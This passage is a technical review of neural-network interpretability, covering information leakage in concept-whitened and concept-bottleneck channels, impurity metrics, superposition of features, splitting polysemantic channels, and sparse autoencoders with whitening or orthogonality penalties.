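A channel can rank every image of its own concept above all other images and still carry information about other concepts. In the earlier set of 100 photographs, the whitened airplane channel has an AUC of 1, but its output also shows whether a photograph contains sky. The output is −0.26 for photographs without sky and either 1.93 or −0.86 for photographs with it. The whitened sky channel likewise shows whether there is an airplane, because it outputs 0.52 only when there is one.

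Researchers use the term "leakage" for information about other concepts that remains in a channel. Here whitening itself caused the leakage by mixing the two exact channels to remove their correlation. The purity figures reported so far measure only how well a channel ranks its own concept, so they cannot detect leakage.

Later layers may be able to use the leaked information. Two ReLU units that read only the airplane channel, one active above 0 and the other below −0.5, would together detect sky. If a ReLU acts directly on the whitened channels, as it does after concept whitening, it turns both −0.86 and −0.26 into 0, so the airplane channel no longer reveals sky. The sky channel still reveals airplanes, because it outputs 0.52 only for photographs that contain one.

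### Handwritten digits in a whitened layer

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested concept whitening for leakage on MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. The concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They put the concept-whitening module in the last convolutional layer and aligned two of its eight channels with "1" and "2". They left "3" unaligned so that one of the other six channels could learn it.

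In most runs, only one of the two aligned channels reached an AUC above 0.8, but Mahinpei and colleagues reported a run in which both exceeded 0.9. The channels in that run were also less correlated, and images of different concepts were less similar, than in an ordinary network, so the layer passed all three checks that Chen and colleagues had used. Choosing a good run was reasonable because the aim was to show that a layer can pass these checks and still leak, but one run does not show how much leakage is typical.

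They then trained a second network to recognise the three concepts from the map of a single channel. It could predict any of the three from any channel, aligned or not, with over 95 percent accuracy. With six equally common digits, always answering "no" would already be right 83 percent of the time. The second network avoided more than 70 percent of the errors that this strategy would make.

Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why the original checks missed this:

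- **The score discards most of the map.** AUC depends on one number per image, but the next layer receives the whole map. Two digits can have the same score and very different maps.
- **Uncorrelated channels can be dependent.** One whitened channel may still determine another, as with a channel and its square.

The experiment supports the first explanation much better than the second. The second network always received a whole map, so its success does not show whether the scores also leaked information about other concepts. Testing that would require trying to predict those concepts from the score alone, with a method that can detect nonlinear relations.

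### Is the test too severe?

Almost any channel might fail this test, whether or not it was whitened. Sliding a filter over a picture of a 2 produces another picture, perhaps only of its edges, in which the 2 is usually still recognisable. Even in the fifth layer of this network, after two rounds of pooling, a map has up to 7 × 7 values, which may be enough to tell six digits apart. Mahinpei and colleagues do not report the same test on the ordinary network or on a channel with random weights, so it is unclear whether whitening increased the leakage, reduced it or made no difference.

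The reply convincingly defends claims about scores. Chen and colleagues claimed that airplanes score highest on the "airplane" axis, which can be true even if the map also shows a runway. The reply is less convincing when someone uses the axis to explain a prediction. In a ResNet-18, another convolution follows even the sixteenth layer, so the rest of the network could respond to the runway in the "airplane" map. An explanation that mentions only the airplane score would then be incomplete.

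This could hardly happen in the digit network, however, because its final layer received only the average of each map after max pooling, which is essentially the score that Chen and colleagues recommend. Mahinpei and colleagues limit their warning to networks whose later layers have access to more than the score.

One could test directly whether later layers use the extra information by replacing a channel's map with one that has the same score but comes from an image of another concept, while keeping all other channels fixed. If the prediction changes, those layers are using something in the map besides the score.

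Mahinpei and colleagues also examined the final layer's weights on the two aligned channels. Both concepts matter equally for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but the weight was 0.874 for the "1" channel and 0.056 for the "2" channel. They conclude that the weights are misleading about which concepts matter. That seems right, but leakage within the two channels may not be the cause. The other six channels may have carried most of the evidence for "2". The weights may also not be on the same scale, because whitening equalises the channels' variance at single locations, not the variance of their averages.

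Other experiments in the same paper show that a concept's score can leak extra information even when it is a single number, though they used concept bottleneck models instead of whitening. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to detect 4s and 5s using images that contained neither digit, so the correct answer was always "no". A second network then classified digits as odd or even using only the two resulting scores. It was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although the concepts gave it no information. The scores varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network used this variation.

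The effect grows with the number of scores. In another experiment, the concepts were arbitrary divisions of the images. With 100 of them, the graded scores predicted whether a number was odd or even with 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 78.3 percent for the exact yes-or-no labels. A score on a whitened axis is also graded, and whitening does not prevent it from varying with other properties of the image.

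### The oracle impurity score

Even a channel that represents its own concept perfectly usually reveals something about other concepts, because the concepts are related. For example, a digit that is a 1 cannot be a 2. A fair measure of leakage should therefore count only the information a channel carries beyond what its concept's label would reveal. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) designed the oracle impurity score to do this.

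It starts with a purity matrix P. Entry (i, j) is the AUC with which a small neural network, trained for the purpose, can predict concept j from channel i. The channel's output can be a single score or a whole map. A second matrix, P*, contains the same AUCs when the true label of concept i replaces the channel. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k)‖P − P*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that each channel reveals exactly as much as its label.

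The table gives both matrices for the airplane and sky photographs.

| Predicting from | "Airplane", from label | "Sky", from label | "Airplane", from whitened channel | "Sky", from whitened channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky | 0.8125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.7 arises because 20 of the 50 photographs with sky contain an airplane. The "airplane" label ranks those 20 above all photographs without sky but ties the other 30 with them, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The exact channels match the labels, so their OIS is 0. For the whitened channels, it is

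OIS = (2/2)√(0.3² + 0.1875²) ≈ 0.35.

After a ReLU, only the sky channel leaks, and the score falls to 0.19. In a real network, noise would blur the three output values and reduce the leakage further.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to learn three independent concepts from artificial data. Each output predicted its own concept almost perfectly, but it also predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, when it should have been at chance (0.5). These figures imply an OIS of roughly 0.25. The true value could be higher, because they used the raw outputs, and a trained predictor might find more information about the other concepts.

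A high OIS does not prove that whitened channels leak information about other concepts. The score includes the diagonal of the matrix, so it rises when a channel fails to represent its own concept, even if nothing leaks. It also squares the differences, so it rises when a channel carries less information about another concept than the label for its own concept does.

### The niche impurity score

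Several channels might together reveal a concept that none of them reveals alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) to detect this. For each concept, one

1. computes the absolute correlation between each channel and the concept's label, using the most strongly correlated location if the channel is a map;
2. sets aside the channels whose correlation is above a threshold β (the concept's "niche");
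3. measures the AUC with which a small network can predict the concept from the remaining channels.

The NIS is the average of this AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the remaining channels predict the concepts no better than chance, and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

For the whitened airplane and sky channels, the correlation with each channel's own concept is 0.97 and with the other concept 0.26. At thresholds below 0.26, no channels remain and the AUC is 0.5. At higher thresholds, the concept can be predicted perfectly from the remaining channel, so the AUC is 1. The NIS is therefore 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 1 = 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.63 for the exact channels, although they contain no information about the other concept beyond the real relation between airplanes and sky. That relation accounts for all of their excess over 0.5, because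 the NIS, unlike the OIS, does not subtract it.

To check both scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two sets of artificial channels for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure set, a channel had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if absent. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so each channel had a perfect AUC for its own concept but also encoded the other four.

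The OIS was 4.7 percent for the pure set and 22.6 percent for the impure set, and the NIS was 66.3 and 72.4 percent, respectively. Four established disentanglement measures differed little between the two sets, and one of them, the mutual information gap, was 99.93 percent for both.

The new scores were therefore more sensitive, but the OIS still missed most of the leakage. If the small networks had decoded the slices perfectly, every AUC in the purity matrix would have been 1 and the OIS about 75 percent. They evidently could not learn to decode such a fine code in their short training. A low OIS is thus weak evidence that a channel is pure, since a larger network might extract more information.

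### Concept whitening under both scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied the scores to concept whitening on dSprites and 3dshapes (also called Shapes3D). They trained each model five times and computed the scores both from each channel's whole map and from the map's pooled mean.

Whole maps leaked more than pooled means on both scores. This agrees with the digit experiment and with the first explanation Mahinpei and colleagues gave for its result. The evidence from the NIS is weaker, however, because a concept might not correlate strongly with any single location in a map, even if it does with the pooled mean. At most thresholds, the concept's own channel would then be among the remaining channels, and the NIS would count its information as leakage. The OIS does not have this problem.

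Even with the maps reduced, concept whitening was at least as impure by the OIS as methods that used no concept labels, while concept bottleneck models were consistently the purest. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that concept labels do not guarantee pure channels. By the NIS, however, the methods trained with concept labels did better than the generative models in the comparison.

Three features of the experiment could have put concept whitening at a disadvantage:

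- Two of the five dSprites concepts describe where the shape is, such as whether it is in one half of the image. A pooled mean discards most information about position, so an aligned channel could hardly represent these concepts, which raises the OIS through the diagonal. The whole map of almost any channel would show the position, which raises it through the other entries.
- For methods without concept labels, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues matched each concept with a channel that predicted it well after training. Concept whitening had to use the channels assigned in advance.
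- In a bottleneck model, the concept labels train the whole network up to the bottleneck. In concept whitening they only rotate the axes, so the channels may have been worse at representing even their own concepts.

Separate figures for the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the matrix would show how much of the OIS was leakage. The reported comparison is good evidence that the aligned channels differed from their labels, but weaker evidence that they contained more information about other concepts than channels trained by other methods did.

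### Criticism of the impurity scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested both scores on "hard" bottleneck models, which should not leak because they pass on only a yes or no for each concept and learn the concepts separately from the task. The NIS was still high on every data set. Among pairs of models with different amounts of leakage, it tended to be higher for the model that leaked less. They conclude that the NIS is not a suitable measure of leakage.

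They found the OIS more useful but unreliable. It was well above zero for hard models, and close to its values for models known to leak. Each calculation trains new small networks, so the score for the same model varied so much that they often could not use it to tell two models apart.

Their alternative uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, H, which measures the uncertainty itself. For channels ĉᵢ and ĉⱼ and labels cᵢ and cⱼ, the interconcept leakage score is

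ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The leakage score for two channels is positive only if the channels share more information than their labels do, so a channel that fails to represent its concept does not count as leaking. The exact airplane and sky channels score 0, and the whitened ones score 0.72. A related measure, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL), compares how much a channel reveals about the class the network has to predict with how much the channel's label reveals about it.

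Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy a model loses when a person corrects its concepts. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones removes leaked information, so accuracy falls if the final layers rely on it. Across eight data sets, this loss correlated with CTL at 0.49 to 0.84 and with the OIS at −0.06 to 0.82. CTL had a stronger correlation than the OIS on all eight, but ICL, which measures the same kind of leakage as the OIS, did on only five. The results therefore support using CTL to measure leakage about the task, but give less reason to replace the OIS as a measure of leakage between concepts.

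Parisini and colleagues tested bottleneck models and concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, but not concept whitening. One could apply their scores to the pooled outputs of a whitened layer, but applying them to whole maps would be harder. The bias in estimates of mutual information depends on the number of dimensions, so comparing a map of 49 values with a yes-or-no label would be unfair.

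### Is leakage always harmful?

The usual objection to leakage is that it makes explanations and corrections unreliable. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its "tumour grade" output, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

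*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is nevertheless necessary. Labelled concepts rarely contain everything needed for a task, so a model that uses only these will often be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the image, Y its class and C the labelled concepts. The representation of concept i has a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. R is all the remainders together, and a subscript −i means all concepts except i.

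- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the labelled concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where Ĉ₋ᵢ is the representation of the other concepts. The part that a correction changes contributes as much about the class as the concept itself does.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the classification loss when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The network then has to use corrected concepts well and keep other necessary information elsewhere.

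He tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 of the 112 available concepts. A bottleneck model designed to avoid leakage classified 47.6 percent of the images correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs reached 73.3 percent with the new term. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.9 and 93.7 percent. Correcting the hybrid model's concepts improved its accuracy further with the new term, but did not help without it.

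This refutes the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. The evidence about interpretability is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five outputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. But 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones, and most of the gain of 26 percentage points probably comes from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model only partially explains its predictions, but argues that a model without leakage has the same limitation when its concepts are incomplete.

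He did not test concept whitening either, but a whitened layer resembles the hybrid model in that its many channels without an assigned concept can carry whatever else the task requires. Information in those channels would not make the named channels less pure, so it could count as benign. Leakage within a named channel's map is harder to call benign, because changing the "airplane" map could also change the network's inferences about sky.

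Adding the new training term to concept whitening would also require a way to correct a concept. In a bottleneck model, one sets the concept's number to its true value. A whitened channel outputs a map, and concept whitening defines how to score that map but not which map should replace it when the correct answer is "airplane".

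## More concepts than channels

Neither whitening nor an orthogonality constraint changes how many channels a layer has. If the layer represents more concepts than it has channels, no constraint can give each concept its own channel. This may well be the usual case. BRODEN alone has labels for 1,197 concepts, while the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network can represent more features than a layer has channels. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it, and the paper assumes that each feature has its own direction in the latent space. In a layer with m channels, at most m directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. In superposition, the network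 uses these overlapping directions to represent the extra features. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activity of several others.

### A network with too few channels

Their basic model squeezes n features, x, into a smaller number of channel outputs, h, and then tries to recover them:

h = Kx, x′ = ReLU(Kᵀh + b).

Each row of K is a filter, each column is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of learned constants. Elhage and colleagues generated the features at random, setting each to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise to a value between 0 and 1. They trained the network to make x′ as close as possible to x, giving more weight to errors in important features.

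With five features and two channels, the result depended on sparsity, meaning how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles. When they were zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had channels.

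### Three features in two channels

A smaller case shows what this means for whitening and orthogonality. Suppose a layer of 1 × 1 filters receives three input channels, each carrying one feature perfectly. The features are independent and have the same variance, σ². The layer has two filters:

- (1, −1/2, −1/2);
- (0, √3/2, −√3/2).

The columns give the directions of the three features in the latent space, which are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120 degrees apart, so their tips form an equilateral triangle. According to Elhage and colleagues, this is the best way to fit three equally important and equally sparse features into two dimensions.

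The inner product of the filters is 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0, and both have a squared length of 1.5, so KKᵀ = 1.5I. The covariance of the outputs is σ²KKᵀ = 1.5σ²I, so the two channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Dividing the filters by √1.5 makes them orthonormal, and centring and rescaling the outputs makes them white. The layer also satisfies convolutional orthogonality, because the patches of 1 × 1 filters do not overlap.

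Yet both channels mix features: the first responds to all three and the second to two of them. Both constraints allow any rotation, but no rotation can fix this. A channel that responds to only one feature would have to be perpendicular to the directions of the other two, and no line in the plane is perpendicular to both. Under any rotation, at most two thirds of a channel's variance can come from one feature, and the first channel already reaches that limit.

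Both constraints can hold while features still interfere, because the constraints apply to the rows of K and interference comes from overlap between its columns. These overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of KᵀK, each −1/2 here. However, the squared entries of KKᵀ and those of KᵀK always have the same sum, so if every feature direction has length one, orthogonal filters of equal length minimize the total squared overlap between features. With three features and two channels, that minimum is 1.5 rather than zero.

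Very different arrangements of features can also reach the minimum total squared overlap. With four features, the filters (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are orthogonal and equally long, but they give the first two features the same direction, so no later layer can tell those two features apart. The filters (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have the same total, but they give the features in each pair opposite directions, so a later ReLU can separate them.

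### Why sparsity makes the difference

In the triangle, a ReLU can recover the features if only one is present. The table shows the readout when each feature is either present (1) or absent (0) and b is zero.

| Features present | Channel outputs h | Kᵀh | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
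| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. When two are present, the readout for each is half its value, and when all three are present, every readout is zero.

If each feature occurs in 1 percent of images, about 3 images in 10,000 contain two or more, so the average squared error of the triangle is about 0.00015. Giving two features a channel each and always guessing the average for the third has an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. If each feature occurs in half of all images, the triangle has an error of 0.56, while giving two features their own channels has an error of 0.25. Training to reduce error therefore favours superposition for rare features and separate channels for common ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*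 (2025) describes the interference terms as the distortion that comes with the extra capacity.

A gallery of each channel's top images would hardly reveal the mixing. When the features are rare, the top images on the first channel all contain the first feature. On the second channel, the top images contain the second feature, and images with the third score lowest.

A ReLU applied directly to the two channels turns the third feature's outputs, (−0.5, −0.87), into (0, 0), so that feature disappears. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees first preserves all three features. The first feature then activates both channels, the second activates only one, and the third activates only the other. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of code when they added a ReLU to the hidden channels of their model. With ten features and five channels, the most important features had their own channels when features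 were present at least 20 percent of the time. Between 20 and 50 percent, two other channels represented three features as a binary code. Below 8 percent, every channel was polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden channels to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At moderate sparsity, many channels had one feature with a large weight and several with small weights. They point out that the strongest activations of such a channel would nearly all come from its main feature, while weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. A channel's top images are misleading in this case because they show little besides the main feature.

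### Which features share a channel

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. With two groups of ten features and ten channels, the directions were nearly perpendicular within each group and overlapped between the groups.

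This would explain why a channel might combine digital clocks with cauliflowers, which seldom appear in the same photograph. It is also a problem for whitening. Features that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky", produce most of the correlation that whitening removes, but they interfere least in these models. Two rare features that never occur together have almost no correlation (only −0.01 if each appears in 1 percent of images), so whitening has almost nothing to remove even though they may share a channel.

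It is unclear how much of this applies to real convolutional networks. Elhage and colleagues trained their models on artificial data and think the exact geometry may be specific to those models. In support of the general idea, they note that a larger share of channels are polysemantic in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and specific things are rarer.

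But polysemantic channels can also occur without superposition. A layer could have enough dimensions for all its features and still represent them along directions that do not match its axes, as with the mixed channels u and v in the section on rotation. The right rotation would then separate the features completely. If the features are in superposition, no rotation can separate them completely, and the layer needs more channels or a description with more directions than channels.

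### Splitting a channel by its inputs

One can add channels before training. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons to reduce interference and improve performance. Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition is valuable mainly when the number of neurons is fixed, and that the real limit is computation. Penalising the size of the hidden outputs removed superposition from their models but made the recovered features less accurate.

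For a finished network, one can instead split its polysemantic channels. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, rely on the same idea as Hesse and colleagues' test, that different channels in the layer below drive a channel's unrelated concepts. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that most activate the channel.
2. For each image, score every channel in the layer below by its activation times the effect of a small change in it on the channel above.
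3. Sort the images into two clusters by these scores.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" channel, and assign any new image to the cluster whose average scores are nearest.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. One channel of the ResNet-50 responded to both lipstick and wild boar. Another responded to white spots on both dark round objects and birds' wings, which is arguably a single concept. Clustering always produces two groups, so the split alone is not evidence that a channel is polysemantic. They therefore used CLIP to compare the image patches. Patches were more alike within a virtual channel and less alike between virtual channels than when the images were clustered by the layer's own activations.

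The activations did worse because they reflect everything in the picture. For a channel that detected vegetation on the horizon, they placed two images far apart if one contained a boat and the other an airplane. The scores from the layer below leave out objects that do not affect the channel. But Dreyer and colleagues did not check the results with people. The top 100 images can also miss a concept that activates the channel less strongly.

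Hesse and colleagues, who found the channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers, build the split into the network. They insert an extra layer in which three channels replace the original one. Suppose the channel computes 2a + 3b + c, where a is an input that matters only for clocks, b one that matters only for cauliflowers, and c one that matters for both. The new channels compute

- 2a + c, for clocks;
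- 3b + c, for cauliflowers;
- c, which the next layer subtracts.

The total, (2a + c) + (3b + c) − c, equals the original, so the predictions do not change. This works only if no ReLU comes between the new channels and the sum. Unlike virtual channels, the new ones are part of the network, so Hesse and colleagues could generate synthetic images that maximise each one. The image for the clock channel still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because of the shared inputs.

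The good separation they measured shows that separating the two concepts did not require orthogonality between filters. The required information was in the incoming weights of a single filter, which KKᵀ reduces to a length. But the split only helps people interpret the network, because the next layer adds the new channels back together and later layers still receive one mixed value for clocks and cauliflowers. The method also needs class labels to find the two concepts, and Hesse and colleagues have so far tried it only on pairs of concepts.

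Splitting also does not combine the parts of a concept spread over several channels. In the triangle, the first channel would split into three pieces and the second into two, giving five pieces for three features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the features themselves instead of dividing channels. It takes the outputs h of a whole layer and computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + d,

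where z holds many more values than h, and b and d are constants. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of D, the decoder, is then the direction of one feature. Some versions, called Top-K, keep only the K largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

For the triangle, we can set D = K, E = Kᵀ and the constants to zero. The autoencoder then turns the two mixed channels into three pure features whenever only one feature is present. If the first two features are present together, it recovers both at half strength, as in the table.

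Unlike a rotation, a sparse autoencoder can describe superposition, because D has more columns than rows. But the description is only approximate, and Hesse and colleagues object that it does not explain what the individual channels do. Elhage and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance how many features to look for.

Researchers have returned to both whitening and orthogonality as ways to improve sparse autoencoders. The two main experiments used language models rather than convolutional filters, but the same mathematics would apply to the outputs of a convolutional layer.

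### Whitening the data first

Sarawatula and Klindt trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of two language models, Pythia-160M (768 dimensions) and Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions). The autoencoders had 16,384 or 65,536 features. They first whitened the activations with PCA, then reversed the whitening on the reconstructions before measuring the error. The table gives averages over both models and all settings.

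| Measure | ReLU, no whitening | ReLU, whitening | Top-K, no whitening | Top-K, whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting a property from one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of false associations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective effect of removing a class's features | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

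The first row is the strongest evidence, because whitening improved the accuracy of both types of autoencoder by more than five percentage points. The other two interpretability measures improved significantly only for the ReLU autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt report these gains as 54 and 372 percent, but the ReLU autoencoders started from low values, and even with whitening they scored below the Top-K autoencoders without whitening.

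To explain the improvement, they simulated two sparse sources mixed into two channels. The directions that gave the sparsest features matched those of the true sources only after whitening. This is expected when there are as many sources as channels, because whitening makes the directions of independent sources perpendicular. But the simulation leaves out superposition. The outputs of the triangle are already white up to scale, so whitening would not help an autoencoder find the three features. Whitening may make the search easier in real networks, where variance differs greatly between directions, but the separation still depends on the extra features and their sparsity.

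### Penalising overlap between features

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, apply an orthogonality penalty to the columns of the decoder. They add to the training objective

λ × the sum of ⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩² over all pairs of features,

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and ⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩ is an inner product. This resembles the soft penalty on filters, but it acts on the overlaps that cause interference. If someone increases feature j by δ and reads every feature by its inner product with the result, the readings of the others change by δ⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩. In the triangle, increasing the first feature by 1 changes each of the other two readings by −1/2.

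As with filters, the penalty cannot reach zero when features outnumber dimensions. For 65,536 unit-length directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the Welch bound implies a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least 0.0205. Random directions would have an overlap of 0.0208, so most of any reduction from the penalty must come from features that overlap more than random directions do. Miller and colleagues found that overlap was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as they increased λ.

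They started with an existing Top-K autoencoder that kept 20 features active, trained it further with the penalty, and inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They then held the decoder fixed and adapted the language model to it. Training used mathematical word problems.

To test whether they could change one feature without disturbing others, the researchers found 12 features for male first names. In 30 problems, they switched off the feature for the name in the text and switched on the feature for another name, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9 percent of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2 percent with no penalty. The share of correct answers did not change significantly. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

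Other measures support the result less clearly. Miller and colleagues compared each answer's wording before and after the swap, since an isolated change should leave most of it unchanged. The overlap was 0.763 without the penalty, fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and rose to 0.773 only with the strongest. The autoencoder with the strongest penalty also used about two thirds as many features, which could account for part of the improvement, for example if the penalty had switched off near-duplicates of the name features.

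The features did not become easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to pick which of five text passages the description fitted. It succeeded 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, with no significant difference between the penalties. The test covered only 300 descriptions, so it could have missed a difference of several points. Still, the features that Miller and colleagues report kept the same meaning at every value of λ, so the penalty apparently did not change what each feature represented. It did change the angles between features, which made them easier to manipulate separately.

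Miller and colleagues also hope that less overlap will make the features more reproducible. They cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. One theorem guarantees that there is only one way to write an output as a combination of at most K given directions if

K < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two of them. With 20 active features, every overlap would have to be below 1/39, or 0.026. That is only about 1.25 times the lowest possible typical overlap of 0.0205, and about a fifth of all pairs of random directions would exceed it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less orthogonal decoder might still give unique answers.

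Even when the combination is unique for given directions, repeated training may find different directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore requires both the directions and the values of z to be nearly the same across training runs. Its experiments show that two autoencoders can have very similar feature directions, as measured by cosine similarity, and still activate different features for the same input.
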